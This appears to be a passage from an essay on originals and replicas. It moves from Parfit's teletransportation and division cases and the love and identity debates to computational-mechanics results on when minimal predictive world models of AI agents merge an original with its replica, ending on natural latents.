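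Someone who widens the idea this far could say that the moon rock has the essence of the moon. But then having that essence seems to mean only that the rock came from the moon, which it did. The first premise is false of moon rocks if an essence is something that spreads by touch. If an essence is just an object's origin, the second premise is false of them, because people who prefer the real rock are right about where it came from.

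Even if both premises are true of some people who want celebrities' sweaters, the conclusion doesn't follow, because the cause of a preference need not be a person's reason for it. A man might have taken up hill walking as a boy because he thought giants lived in the hills, but if he now walks for the views, his love of walking isn't a mistake. Paul Rozin, who pioneered research on contagion, suggests that our horror of a killer's belongings is left over from a biological defence against disease. Something similar might explain why a granddaughter cares about touch at all, but her reason for wanting the ring is that her grandmother wore it, which is true. *The Vanity of Small Differences* makes a related point about art, that contagion effects are not clearly irrational even if they are rooted in magical thinking.

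This reply doesn't help people who value an original because of the false belief. Chan and colleagues mention research in which people expected to play sport better with equipment that a star athlete had touched. Someone who buys a champion's golf club because he thinks it contains the champion's skill is mistaken, although the extra confidence may help his game. The participant who wrote that a copy of *Dawn* has no soul may be mistaken too, if she meant it literally. The sceptic can add that the granddaughter is fooling herself, and that the history she cites is a respectable excuse for a feeling that depends on the belief in essences.

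Psychologists could test that suspicion. Newman, Diesendruck and Bloom measured sensitivity to contagion with questions such as whether participants would eat their favourite soup after somebody had stirred it with a used but thoroughly washed flyswatter. People who are more sensitive to contagion have a stronger desire to own an admired celebrity's things. If people who would happily eat the soup did not care whether they had their grandmother's ring or a perfect replica, the sceptic's first premise would look much stronger. If they still insisted on the ring she wore, they would need another reason.

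## The teleported person and the duplicate

If a granddaughter can reasonably refuse a perfect replica of her grandmother's ring, a man can surely refuse to be replaced by a perfect replica of himself. But the philosopher Derek Parfit thought the man would have little to object to.

### The trip to Mars

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a man who travels to Mars by Teletransporter. He steps into a cubicle on Earth and presses a button. A scanner destroys his brain and body while recording the exact state of all his cells. The record reaches Mars by radio three minutes later, and another machine there uses it to build a brain and body exactly like his from new matter. The man who wakes up on Mars seems to remember pressing the button and has the traveller's shaving cut from that morning.

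Parfit calls this *Simple Teletransportation*. Some readers think it is just the fastest way to travel. Others think that the traveller dies when he presses the button, and that the man on Mars is someone else exactly like him.

Several years later the traveller presses the button again and nothing seems to happen. The attendant explains that a new scanner can record his blueprint without destroying his body, and that he will soon be able to talk to his replica on Mars by video. Then a man in a white coat tells him that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he will probably die within a few days. Parfit calls this the *Branch-Line Case*. The replica tries to console the traveller by telling him that he loves the traveller's wife, will look after the children, and will finish the book the traveller is writing. The traveller has to admit that the replica could finish it as well as he could.

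When the traveller survives for a few days, he and his replica are plainly two people, since if one pinches himself the other feels nothing. But the machine on Mars works the same way whether or not the traveller survives, so it is tempting to conclude that the replica is somebody else in both cases.

Philosophers disagree even about the simple case. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, 35 per cent accepted or leaned towards the view that the traveller survives when the machine uses new matter, 40 per cent towards the view that the traveller dies, and 25 per cent gave some other answer. A psychological account of what makes someone the same person over time was favoured by 705 respondents, but 555 said that the traveller survives, so at least 150 of those who favoured the psychological account did not choose survival. The survey had a response rate of 23 per cent, and its two main options don't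 fit Parfit's view that the choice between them matters much less than it seems to.

### Why Parfit thinks identity is not what matters

There are two obvious accounts of what makes a person today the same person as someone tomorrow. On the *Physical Criterion*, enough of the brain must continue to exist as the brain of a living person. On the *Psychological Criterion*, overlapping chains of memories, intentions and other mental connections must link the two. Both also require that the continuity not branch. The replica fails the physical test but passes the psychological one if any reliable cause of the continuity counts, including radio signals.

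Parfit argues that whichever account is right, identity is not what we should care about. His main argument, in *Why Our Identity Is Not What Matters*, uses brain surgery instead of a scanner. People have survived the loss of one half of the upper brain, and he supposes that in his own case either half could do the work of both. He also supposes that he is one of identical triplets, and that his body and his brothers' brains are fatally injured.

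1. If surgeons destroyed half of his brain and moved the other half into one brother's body, he would survive.
2. If they moved one half into each brother's body, his relation to each of the two resulting people would be the same as his relation to the single survivor.
3. He could not be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing could make him one of them rather than the other. So he would be neither.
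4. His relation to each would still contain everything that made the single transplant worth having.

So identity was not what made the single transplant worth having. Parfit asks, "How could a double success be a failure?" He compares someone who regards division as death to someone who thinks a drug that doubles his remaining years would kill him. The only difference is that in division the extra years run side by side.

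The third premise is less obvious to people who don't study philosophy. In experiments by Angelica Weaver and John Turri, participants consistently judged that the same person existed in two places at once. If that judgement were coherent, the patient could survive as both of his brothers, and the argument would fail. Parfit replies that the two could later play tennis or fight a duel without recognising each other. We would then have to say that one person was playing tennis against himself without knowing it.

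Parfit's view of what a person is makes the conclusion easier to accept. Suppose a club stops meeting, and years later some of its members start one with the same name and rules. If the old rules don't cover this, there may be no answer to whether it is the same club, but somebody who knows who met, when and under what rules isn't missing any fact. Parfit thinks the same is true of people. He imagines surgeons replacing your cells with cells modelled on Greta Garbo's. If they replace a few, you wake up with a new liking for acting. If they replace them all, a replica of Garbo wakes up and you don't. He finds it hard to believe that somewhere in between, a few more cells make the difference between your life and your death. Something like a soul, which is either wholly there or not there at all, could make that difference, but he sees no good evidence that we have one.

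### From the surgeon to the scanner

The argument from division doesn't cover the replica, because each brother has half of the patient's brain but the man on Mars has none of the traveller's. Parfit therefore also needs to claim that the cause of psychological continuity doesn't matter. He supports this by imagining an artificial eye that gives a blind person exactly the visual experiences she used to have. We might refuse to call this seeing, but it would be just as good.

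In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Parfit gives a more careful argument using two operations on a patient whose brain cells all have a fatal defect. In the first, surgeons replace a hundredth of his brain at a time, so his brain survives, as a ship survives the gradual replacement of its planks. In the second, they remove all the old parts before inserting the same new ones. On the Physical Criterion, he survives the first operation and dies in the second. Yet both produce a brain made of the same new cells, and they differ only in the order of removing and inserting. Parfit thinks this difference could not matter so much in itself.

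Parfit generalises this into what Mark Johnston called an *argument from below*. Personal identity just consists in certain other facts about bodies and minds, and if one fact just consists in others, only the others can matter, so identity can't matter. Johnston objects that the smaller facts might matter because of what they add up to. Everything may consist in facts about particles, and no particle matters by itself, but it would be absurd to conclude that nothing matters. Parfit replies that he means a closer relation than the one between people and particles. He thinks that once we know all about the body and the mind, the only question left is whether to call the resulting person by the old name, and that it is irrational to care about a word.

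Someone who values originals can accept that reply and still disagree with Parfit. The granddaughter cares that her grandmother wore this piece of gold, which is one of the underlying facts, and not whether English speakers call it "the same ring". A person could similarly care about having the brain he was born with. Parfit would say that this matters little in itself, and most of his readers probably agree when the only difference is the order in which a surgeon works. But that is a judgement about what is worth caring about, and the argument from below does not establish it.

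Parfit (1987) says that the dying man on the branch line should regard his prospect as "about as good as ordinary survival", and notes that his own view is close to the Buddhist view of the self. If the two are about equal, ordinary survival could also be about as bad as the dying man's prospect. *You Survive Teletransportation* argues that there is no relevant difference between the machine and ordinary life, so anyone who survives one survives the other, but admits that this may show that we have little reason to care about surviving at all.

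### Bodies, doubles and closest continuers

The simplest way to resist Parfit is to hold that each of us is a human animal. Eric Olson has defended this view with a short argument. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it is thinking. You are the only thing in your chair that is thinking, so you are that animal. An animal cannot survive the destruction of its whole body, so the traveller dies and the machine on Mars makes a new animal.

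Parfit later replied that a human animal thinks only because part of it does, and that each of us is the part that thinks. Olson (2015) disputes this in *On Parfit's view that we are not human beings*. A more serious problem for Parfit's opponents is that the animal view could be right about identity without showing that identity matters. Suppose a man is partly paralysed, and his identical twin is dying of a brain disease. Surgeons could graft the man's head onto his twin's healthy body. If people are simply their bodies, the man would die, and the patient who woke up would be his twin, wrongly believing he was the man. Parfit thinks the man should accept the operation anyway, because somebody with his brain, his memories and his plans would be able to walk. Many people drawn to the animal view would probably agree.

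Otsuka (2017), in *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, accepts Parfit's conclusion about division but not about replicas. He points to what we can look forward to or dread. If a surgeon is about to put the halves of your brain into two bodies and then torture both, you should dread it as you would dread your own torture. But suppose a scanner will vaporise you at midnight, and soon afterwards your replica will have a candlelit evening with a film star you have always adored. Otsuka thinks you would feel envy rather than anticipation, and would ask the scientists to wait a few hours.

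Otsuka explains the difference by comparing division to an amoeba splitting. The old amoeba ceases to exist but becomes each of the new ones, whereas the replica merely replaces you. In his view, you can become someone else only if a part of you survives as part of that person. It is unclear how large that part has to be. It would be odd for your envy to turn into anticipation just because the machine on Mars used one of your old cells. Otsuka claims only that a surviving part is necessary, so he can deny that one cell is enough, but then he faces the same gradual series of cases that Parfit used with Garbo. Parfit admits that he would not look forward to his replica's life either. He attributes this to an illusion about what we are, and thinks the feeling may weaken once we see through it.

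Bernard Williams had seen the trouble with copies in the 1950s. In his example, a man called Charles wakes up with what seem to be Guy Fawkes's memories, and we are tempted to say that Fawkes has returned. But Charles's brother Robert could wake up in the same condition, and they can't both be Fawkes. Applied to the Teletransporter, the *reduplication argument* has three premises:

1. Whether a future person is you depends only on the relation between the two of you, not on what happens to anyone else.
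2. If machines on Mars and on Io, a moon of Jupiter, each built a replica of you, neither would be you.
3. Your relation to the replica on Mars is the same whether or not there is another on Io.

So the replica on Mars is not you, even if he is the only one. The argument is valid, and its first premise is attractive, since it would be strange if a man on Mars could cease to be you because of something scientists did near Jupiter. But the argument seems to prove too much, because it also applies to brains. Suppose that half of your brain is already in your brother Jack's body, and a surgeon is carrying the other half to your brother Bill. If Williams's first premise is right, whether you wake up in Jack's body can't depend on whether the surgeon drops that half. Williams would have to deny that you could survive with half a brain in a new body, which is hard to do, since people do survive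 with half a brain in their old one. Parfit keeps the thought behind the premise but applies it to what matters. He says your relation to the person in Jack's body is equally worth having whatever happens to Bill, even though we can call it identity only if the operation on Bill fails.

Robert Nozick rejected the first premise. On his *closest continuer* theory, a future person is you if he continues you closely enough and more closely than anyone else does. The lone replica can therefore be the traveller, if copying by radio counts as close enough. On the branch line, the man who walks out of the cubicle has the traveller's body as well as his memories, so he is the closer continuer and the replica is somebody else. If two replicas are equally close, neither is the traveller. Barrette explains in *The Rationality of Self-Revolutions* (2008) that for Nozick a tie need not be like death, because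 how much you care about a continuer usually depends on how close he is, and both may be very close.

The objection is that your survival now depends on what happens near Jupiter. Nozick can reply that many facts depend on other things in this way, such as whether you are the tallest person in a room. That is a good answer if identity is only a way of sorting people, but it is less comforting if being you is supposed to matter enormously. Barrette also worries that, because the theory measures closeness by what the person himself cares about, it seems to imply that he remains the same person however much his deepest values change.

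Nozick meant the theory to cover objects as well as people. If a scanner destroyed the grandmother's ring and built a perfect replica, the replica could count as the ring, provided nothing else continued it better. The granddaughter would presumably say the replica was not close enough, because she cares more about the ring's contact with her grandmother's hand than about its shape.

### What the traveller's wife should want

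The traveller wants to know whether he has anything to fear, and his wife wants to know whether she would be losing him. Most of the arguments above help only with his question, because they concern which future experiences he can expect to have. His wife doesn't expect to have those experiences, whether or not the person who arrives is him. Otsuka similarly argues that a father may prefer to suffer torture himself rather than have his child suffer it, but can't dread the child's pain in the way he dreads his own. So even if Parfit is right that the traveller has nothing to fear, his wife could still be right to grieve.

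In Parfit's story, the traveller's wife has used the machine many times. Anyone who thinks it kills its users must say the traveller has been living with one replica after another, and he shows no sign of minding. But he has never had to choose between two versions of her. Suppose that in the branch-line case she can spend the next few days either with the dying man on Earth or with his healthy replica on Mars.

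If love is a response to someone's qualities, such as his kindness or his way of telling a story, she has no reason to prefer the man on Earth. The replica has all of these qualities, and will have them for forty years longer. Even without replicas, this account of love seems to imply that she should leave her husband for any stranger who is kinder and tells better stories. Its defenders can say that she loves a particular combination of qualities that no stranger has, but the replica has that combination too.

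Robert Kraut compared love to proper names. On Saul Kripke's account, "Aristotle" names a particular man because a chain of use goes back to him, not because he fits a description. It would still be his name if he had never taught Alexander the Great. Similarly, a wife may have fallen in love with her husband for his wit, but her love is now attached to *him* and would not move to someone else equally witty. The replica fits every description of her husband and is still not the man she loves. This is a good account of how people love, but it doesn't show that they have reason to love that way, because we don't need a reason to keep using a name for the same man, whereas we do ask whether somebody's devotion makes sense.

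Niko Kolodny thinks that love is a way of valuing a relationship, and that the history two people share justifies it. On this view, the wife has a reason to love the man on Earth and not the replica, because she has been married to him for years and has never met the replica. Christopher Grau, whose example of Hendrix's guitars Matthes borrowed, also thinks that a beloved person is irreplaceable because of history, much as an original painting is. In Matthes's terms, the husband can be the focus of the wife's love and their years together its basis, which answers the objection that she would be caring about her marriage instead of him.

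On this view she should stay on Earth, and the man's death will be a real loss to her. It is harder to say what she should do about the replica afterwards. If everybody travelled by Teletransporter, couples might come to treat a marriage as passing to the replica, much as the standing of one hall at Ise passes to the next. Parfit thinks they would be right to do so. He imagines moving to a community where people use such machines and falling in love with Mary Smith. He says that after she has used the machine, he both would and ought to love her replica, though this is not a moral "ought".

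Williams thought our idea of love would start to collapse in a world with several replicas of the same beloved person. According to *What Matters in Love* (2018), Parfit agreed with him about cases in which several replicas exist at once, but thought love could go on as before if there was only ever one at a time. That prediction is plausible, since Mary's lover would soon have a shared history with her replica too. But someone may still die each time she travels. Cohen's case for keeping what exists would still give her lover a reason to ask her to take the spaceship.

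Keeping the wife from finding out would not help either. In Parfit's 1987 version of the story, the replica points out that the traveller's friends and relatives may never know the difference. But if his wife cares whether the man she is living with is the man she married, she is in the same position as the museum visitors with the swapped pen.

### What physics allows

Physics puts a limit on perfect copies. In 1982 William Wootters and Wojciech Zurek, and independently Dennis Dieks, proved the *no-cloning theorem*: no machine can copy an unknown quantum state exactly. Suppose that there were such a machine. Given a particle whose spin points up, it would produce two that point up, and given one that points down, two that point down. But a particle can also be in an equal combination of up and down. Quantum mechanics is linear, so what the machine does to the combination follows from what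 it does to each part. Its output would be

(|↑↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/√2,

a combination of "both up" and "both down". Two separate copies of the original state would instead be

(|↑↑⟩ + |↑↓⟩ + |↓↑⟩ + |↓↓⟩)/2,

which includes the mixed cases as well. These are different states, so the machine has failed.

An unknown state can be moved, however. In 1993 Charles Bennett and five colleagues described *quantum teleportation*, and experimenters have since done it with single particles. The sender and the receiver each hold one of a pair of entangled particles, whose measurement results are correlated in a way that no ordinary pair can match. The sender measures her particle together with the one whose state she wants to send. She gets one of four results and reports it by an ordinary signal. The receiver then makes one of four adjustments, depending on the result, and his particle takes on the state. The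 sender's measurement destroys the state at her end, and she never learns what it was.

If copying a person meant copying the exact quantum state of every particle, Parfit's scanner could not work. A record sent by radio can be used twice, so a complete record of the state would allow cloning, which quantum mechanics forbids. A quantum version of the machine could produce the simple case but never the branch line, so the traveller would have at most one successor. That would not satisfy Williams, because only physics would rule out a second successor, and he wanted a relation that logically could not hold between one person and two.

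But copying a person almost certainly doesn't require that much detail. Warmth and passing air constantly change the quantum states of the particles in our bodies, and nobody thinks this kills us. Memory and character must depend on sturdier things, such as which brain cells connect to which and how strongly, and the theorem no more forbids copying those than it forbids copying a book. If something in us did depend on finer detail, a copy that lacked it would presumably think or act differently, and so fail a practical test. Parfit distinguishes cases that break the laws of nature from those that are merely beyond our technology. A replica accurate enough to satisfy the traveller's wife, his doctors and the replica himself is beyond our technology but breaks no known law of nature. A very slight inaccuracy also wouldn't change the disputes about identity and love, because neither Otsuka nor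 Kolodny objects to the replica on grounds of accuracy.

### A duplicate with a point of view

A replica of a person, unlike a replica of a ring, has experiences. Parfit defines a *quasi-memory* as an apparent memory of an experience that somebody really had, caused in the right way by that experience. In one example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memories of Venice into Jane's brain. She seems to remember lightning over a white church, and can work out that the memory is Paul's because she has never been to Italy. The replica's memories of life before the scan are all quasi-memories of the traveller's experiences, but he has no separate past to compare them with, as Jane does. If the traveller thinks "Snow is falling" just before he presses the button, the replica can wake up, think "So it must be cold", and believe that he had both thoughts. Parfit's story assumes that the replica has all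 of the traveller's memories, which is what some of the children doubted about the copied hamster.

The replica's certainty that he is the traveller is no evidence that he is, since he would feel just as certain either way. We can't question a replica of a drawing, so we have to ask the people who handled it. On the branch line, where the replica knows about the man on Earth, he may, unlike a drawing, come to mind very much that he is not the original.

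The husband's replica also has interests of his own. Nobody is worse off if the granddaughter leaves the replica ring in a drawer, but if the wife turns away the replica of her husband, he loses a woman he loves and a marriage he seems to remember from its first day, and he never chose to be in that position. The years she spent with her husband explain why she might not want the replica in his place, but they don't entitle her to treat the replica as disposable.

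## When a predictive world model must merge original and replica

The traveller's wife can prefer the man on Earth to his replica because she can think of them as two different men, however alike they are. An AI system could have that kind of preference only if its world model also distinguished the original from the replica, and a model built purely for prediction may not need to. *Computational mechanics*, a field that grew out of statistical physics, has exact results about which distinctions a predictor needs.

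### Histories with the same future

Suppose a machine prints a 0 or a 1 every second, and you want to predict what it will print from now on. You usually need much less than the complete printout. If the machine tosses a coin each time, the printout doesn't help and you can throw it away. If it alternates between 0 and 1, you need only the last digit.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014) describe a harder case, the even process, in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*. It prints 1s only in blocks of even length. After an odd number of 1s the next digit must be another 1, and otherwise a 0 and a 1 are equally likely. No fixed number of recent digits is always enough to forecast it, because the current run of 1s may be longer than the stretch you kept. But you can discard the digits if you keep track of whether the length of the current run is odd or even.

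In 1989, James Crutchfield and Karl Young introduced the general rule that two histories belong in the same group if and only if they give the same probabilities for every sequence that could come next, whatever its length. These groups are the *causal states* of the process. The coin-tossing machine has one, and the alternating machine and the even process have two each. "Causal" here means only that one kind of event regularly leads to certain others with certain probabilities.

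Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999) proved in *Computational Mechanics* that the causal states predict the future as well as the complete history does, and that no other grouping of histories does so with less memory. They also proved that the causal states are the only grouping with both properties, ignoring histories with zero probability.

They prove this by considering a rival grouping that lumps together histories with different forecasts. A weather forecaster who can't distinguish days with a 90 per cent chance of rain from days with a 10 per cent chance has to say 50 per cent on both, which leaves her more uncertain than necessary. Similarly, any group that mixes histories from two causal states predicts worse than the causal states do. A rival that predicts equally well can therefore differ only by splitting causal states. For example, you could split them by the first digit that the coin-tossing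 machine ever printed, but you would then be storing one bit that never improves a forecast.

The words "of any length" matter because, as Shalizi and Crutchfield point out, someone who needs to forecast only the next few digits can use less memory by merging histories whose forecasts differ only further ahead. Causal states are the best solution to the hardest version of the task, which is to predict the whole future.

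### A robot with a pack of cards

What an agent observes depends partly on what it does, so the definition has to cover actions too. Barnett and Crutchfield extended causal states to systems with inputs. Rosas, Boyd and Baltieri (2025), in *AI in a vat*, apply the extension to the problem of building simulated worlds in which to test AI agents. In symbols, the predictive equivalence of two histories h and h′ means that

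P(y₁…y_L | h, a₁…a_L) = P(y₁…y_L | h′, a₁…a_L)

for every length L, every sequence of actions a₁…a_L and every sequence of observations y₁…y_L. The actions include ones that the agent will never take. The model that has one state for each group of equivalent histories is the *ε-transducer* (a transducer turns inputs into outputs and keeps an internal state as it goes). It is also the *predictive quotient*, since it treats all predictively equivalent histories as one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where agents learn by trial and error, use the same construction under the name of predictive state representations.

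Rosas and colleagues illustrate the idea with a robot that handles a pack of 13 cards. It can move the top card to the bottom or shuffle the pack, and it sees only the colour of the top card. The cards can lie in about 6.2 billion orders, but most of the differences between them are irrelevant to the robot. If you swapped the three of hearts with the nine of hearts, it would never observe anything different. It also has no use for anything it saw before the last shuffle, because a shuffle breaks any connection between the old order and the new one.

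The ε-transducer must keep the order of the colours the robot has seen since the last shuffle. According to Rosas and colleagues, the robot needs to remember only how many red and how many black cards it has seen. Those counts are enough to predict the next card on the first pass through the pack. But after 13 moves the cards repeat in the same order, so a robot that saw red then black should expect something different from one that saw black then red. Predictive equivalence covers futures of every length, so these two histories are not equivalent even on the first pass. If six of the cards are red and seven are black, the ε-transducer has 3,431 states. That is far more than the roughly 170 that Rosas and colleagues suggest, but still nearly two million times fewer than the number of possible orders of the cards.

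Rosas and colleagues call a model *predictive* if its state contains no information about the future beyond what the history contains, which is true of every model that computes its state from the history. They prove that all predictive models of the same environment reduce, by merging states, to the ε-transducer. Cifuentes (2026), in *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, gives a short proof. For each state of a predictive model, it picks any history that could have led to that state and matches the state with that history's group. The choice of history doesn't matter, because all the histories that could have led to a state share its forecasts and so belong to the same group. The ε-transducer is therefore the one minimal predictive model, and every other consists of it plus extra detail.

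Once the ε-transducer has merged two histories, it also never needs the difference between them to make a forecast. Suppose two equivalent histories continue with the same action and the same observation. If the longer histories led to different predictions about a later event, the shorter ones would have led to different predictions about that observation followed by that event, so they would not have been equivalent.

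### Two rings in two boxes

The robot with the cards lost nothing by ignoring the difference between the three and the nine of hearts, because it never saw that difference. The problem is harder when the robot did see which object was the original and which was the replica.

Suppose a robot watches someone put a grandmother's ring in one box and a perfect replica in another. The original is equally likely to go in the left or right box. From then on, nothing the robot could observe depends on which box holds the original. The rings give the same result in every test, nobody kept a record, and nobody who knows the answer will ever tell the robot. A real house might always contain some trace of the placement, but we assume here that this one doesn't.

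The robot then has to give the granddaughter one of the rings. The original is worth 10 to her and the replica 2, measured by how much she wants each. She can't tell them apart, so she will thank the robot either way. The robot doesn't receive the 10 or the 2 as a signal. If it did, a model that also tracked reward would have something more to predict.

The robot has one of two histories, "original left" or "original right". Both give the same probabilities for what it will see, whatever it does next, whether it opens a box, hands over a ring or waits for a year. The histories are therefore predictively equivalent, and the ε-transducer has a single state for both.

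A robot that keeps its full history always hands over the right ring and earns 10. A robot with the merged state has to make the same choice, or toss the same coin, in both cases. If it always chooses the left box, it averages

½ × 10 + ½ × 2 = 6,

and it does no better by always choosing the right box or by choosing at random. The merger costs the granddaughter 4 on average, although the robot's forecasts are exactly as good as before.

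Merging loses only what the robot saw on this occasion. If people put the original in the left box nine times out of ten, a designer could program the robot always to hand over the left ring, and it would average 9.2 without remembering anything. The placement the robot saw, like the first digit the coin-tossing machine printed, takes one bit of memory and doesn't help prediction, but remembering the placement is worth 4 to the granddaughter.

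### Ledgers, messengers and questions

Suppose that somebody wrote the placement in a ledger that the robot can open. The robot would read "left" after one history and "right" after the other, so the two histories are no longer equivalent and the ε-transducer has a state for each. This is so even if the robot never opens the ledger, because the definition of equivalence covers every course of action. The ledger is therefore a reason for the model to keep the placement, but it also means that the robot doesn't need to remember it, since it could look up the answer before choosing a ring.

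If the ledger burns and no other record exists, the histories become equivalent at that moment. A minimal predictive model would keep the placement on Monday, while the ledger still exists, and drop it on Tuesday, after the fire. The rings haven't moved, but a robot that had not yet handed one over would now average 6 instead of 10.

The case is more awkward if the robot can't reach the ledger and there is one chance in 1,000 that somebody else will read it out. The probability of hearing "left" is 0.001 after the history "original left" and zero after "original right", so the exact quotient still keeps the two states apart. But the placement carries only 0.001 bit about the future on average, because hearing the ledger would supply one bit and the chance of hearing it is 0.001.

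A designer who wants to save memory might reasonably accept a small prediction error here. The merged model would give "left" and "right" a probability of 0.0005 each, which is very nearly correct. It would use one bit less memory, and its predictions would be worse by a thousandth of a bit. However, the granddaughter still loses 4 on average if the robot has to choose before anyone reads the ledger. Her loss would be the same if the chance of a reading were one in a million, even though the predictive reason to store the placement would then be weaker.

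Cifuentes studied how far such approximations can go. The error at each step is the share of probability that the simplified model puts in the wrong place, which for the merged rings is 0.0005 on the occasion when someone might read the ledger. Suppose that the error at every step, and in the starting state, is at most ε, and that each further step into the future counts for less by a factor γ. Cifuentes proves that the total error is then at most

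ε / (1 − γ)².

With γ = 0.9, the merged rings have a total error of at most 0.05, compared with 9 for two models that disagreed completely.

This result depends largely on discounting the distant future. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance *every day* that somebody reads the ledger out. Each day's forecast is still off by only 0.0005, but the chance of at least one reading within 1,000 days is 63 per cent, so the placement carries 0.63 bit of information about that period. Cifuentes gives an example in which the two models' long-run forecasts disagree completely, however small the error at each step. Whether a model that allows small errors drops the placement therefore depends on how far ahead its designers want it to predict.

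Whether the model must keep the placement also depends on whether its designer wants good forecasts overall or in every situation that could arise. Suppose there is one chance in 1,000 that a messenger will come to the door, and that any messenger who comes will read out the ledger the next day. Once the messenger has arrived, the robot's two histories imply completely different forecasts for the next day, but the merged model can give only even odds. Cifuentes proves that two environments can be almost indistinguishable overall while their minimal predictive models remain far apart, because very unlikely histories lead to very different futures. A designer who wants accurate forecasts after every possible history, however improbable, therefore has to keep the placement.

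Instead of reading out a ledger, someone may ask the robot which box holds the original and check its answer. If the robot says "left", it will hear "correct" after one history and "wrong" after the other, so the states stay separate. Someone who can't check the answer will nod whatever the robot says, so the histories remain equivalent.

A check by somebody else also doesn't distinguish the two histories if the robot never finds out the result. Suppose the granddaughter learns from an old diary a year later that she has the replica, and is heartbroken. If no news of this ever reaches the robot, its two histories were equivalent all along, although the difference mattered a great deal to her. Predictive equivalence concerns what this particular agent could observe, so an original and a replica can be equivalent for the robot even though other people can tell which is which.

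In all these cases the robot's full history identifies the original. It may not if somebody has had a chance to swap the rings out of the robot's sight. If a coin toss decided whether to swap them, the original is now equally likely to be in either box whatever the robot saw. The robot with the full history also averages 6, and the merger costs nothing. The robot is in the position of MSCHF's buyers, who could not have found the Warhol by remembering more. If instead the chance of a swap is q, the full history earns

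2 + 8 × max(q, 1 − q),

which is 10 if nobody ever swaps the rings, 9.2 if the chance is one in ten, and 6 if it is one in two.

The robot could also have both a coin-toss swap and a ledger that records the first placement. The ε-transducer then keeps the two histories apart because they lead to different ledger entries, even though knowing the history no longer helps the granddaughter find her grandmother's ring. In the original example, this minimal model dropped the one bit she needed.

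### When a model has no choice

A predictive model has to merge "original left" and "original right" only if two conditions hold. First, nothing the agent could observe in future, whatever it does, depends on which ring is the original. Second, the model is minimal, meaning it has no more states than prediction requires. If its designers allow small errors, the first condition is weaker, and future observations can depend very slightly on which ring is the original.

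The second condition matters because a model that exists only to predict can still represent origin, even if origin makes no difference to any prediction. Rosas and colleagues prove that the complete history, with nothing merged, is a valid world model. They compare it to Funes, the Jorge Luis Borges character who can't forget anything. Many models between that one and the ε-transducer predict equally well, including the ε-transducer plus a single bit for the rings.

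There must therefore be some other reason to make the model as small as possible, such as limited memory or a preference for simplicity. Shalizi and Crutchfield appeal to Occam's Razor, the principle that it is pointless to do with more what you can do with less, and say that it "all but forces us" to use the causal states. That is reasonable when the only job is to predict. But a robot that also has to hand over the right ring can't do that job as well without the bit that distinguishes the original from the replica, so Occam's Razor gives no reason to remove it.

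### Models with hidden states

The theorem about a single minimal model covers only predictive models. A world model can also have *hidden states*, which the agent can't work out from its history. For instance, one model of the robot's environment uses the order of all the cards as its state, including cards the robot hasn't seen yet. Such models are common because it is natural to describe a pack by the order of its cards.

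A model of this kind can be smaller than the smallest predictive one. In the version with six red and seven black cards, merging all the orders of the pack that show the same colours in the same places leaves 1,716 states, about half of the ε-transducer's 3,431. The merged model needs fewer because it describes only how the cards lie, whereas the ε-transducer also needs states for when the robot has seen only some of them.

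However, merging states in different hidden-state models of the same environment can give different results. In Cifuentes's example, a machine prints a dollar sign and then prints either 0 for ever or 1 for ever, with equal probability. In one model, the machine tosses a single coin at the start and keeps printing the result. In the other, it tosses two hidden coins, and the agent's next action determines which result it prints from then on. The agent sees the result of only one coin, so it can't tell which model is right.

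Merging cannot bring the two models to a common form. If the two secret coins show 0 and 1, what the machine prints next depends on the agent's action. The one-coin model has no such state, because in each of its states the machine prints the same thing whatever the agent does. Cifuentes proves that allowing errors doesn't help, because any attempt to match the models gets at least one case completely wrong.

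A similar arrangement can prevent a merge that would lose a ring's origin. The house with the two boxes might also have two lamps, which come on or stay off at random each evening. If the original is in the left box, the lamps are equally likely to be both on or both off. If it is in the right box, exactly one lamp is on, and it is equally likely to be either. The robot can look at only one lamp each evening.

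Whichever lamp the robot looks at, the lamp is on with probability one half, wherever the original is. What the robot saw on earlier evenings doesn't change this, so no observation it could make depends on the origin. The ε-transducer merges the two histories as before and predicts on and off with equal probability every evening.

A model that follows the lamps themselves has four states: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. You can't merge any two of these, because they differ in at least one lamp and the robot might look at that one. The states also determine the origin, since the original is in the left box if and only if the lamps match, so you can't remove the origin by merging states. This hidden-state model still gives exactly the same probabilities as the ε-transducer.

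Merging fails here because it can only join states that have the same forecasts, and no two of the four lamp states do. The states are still redundant, because an even mixture of "both on" and "both off" gives the same forecasts as an even mixture of "only the first on" and "only the second on". Rosas and colleagues show that you can remove this kind of redundancy by letting the model use negative numbers where probabilities would normally go. Each environment has a unique minimal model of this kind, up to a change of coordinates, and for the house with the lamps that model does not record the object's origin. However, you can't run such a model as a simulation, because nothing can happen with a negative probability.

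The robot can't see both lamps, so to use the four-state model it must track how likely each state is. After it sees the original go into the left box, it should give "both on" and "both off" a probability of one half each. After it sees the original go into the right box, it should split the probability equally between the two states with one lamp on. A robot that keeps these beliefs can always find the grandmother's ring and earns 10.

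But the robot's beliefs are a function of its history, so they form a predictive model and the theorem applies to them. The two beliefs give identical forecasts for every future evening. Rosas and colleagues prove that merging all the beliefs that give the same forecasts always produces the ε-transducer, whatever hidden states the beliefs were about. The four-state model of the house still includes the origin, but the robot's beliefs lose it if someone compresses them to what prediction requires.

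## Records of origin and what trained networks retain

In the house with the lamps, two models made identical forecasts, but only one had states that determined which ring was the original. Someone who wants an AI system to respect the difference between an original and its replica needs to know when she can count on the system's model to represent it. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) answers a general version of this question for two idealised reasoners called Alice and Bob.

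### When a variable must appear in both models

Alice and Bob can agree on every probability concerning a set of observables and still explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell require that anyone who knew the value of either person's latent variable could learn nothing about one observable from another. They call this *mediation*. For example, the first hundred rolls of a die with an unknown bias help you predict the next hundred only because they are evidence about the bias. Once you know the bias, the earlier rolls don't help.

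Alice wants a guarantee that anyone who knew Bob's variable could work out hers, whichever mediating variable Bob uses. Her variable therefore needs a second property, *redundancy*, meaning that you can determine its value from any one of the observables alone. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes very close to having both properties. You can measure it in any part of the container, and once you know it, examining the molecules in one part doesn't help you predict those in a distant part. Wentworth and Lorell call a variable with both properties a *natural latent*, and prove that Alice has her guarantee if and only if her variable is one.

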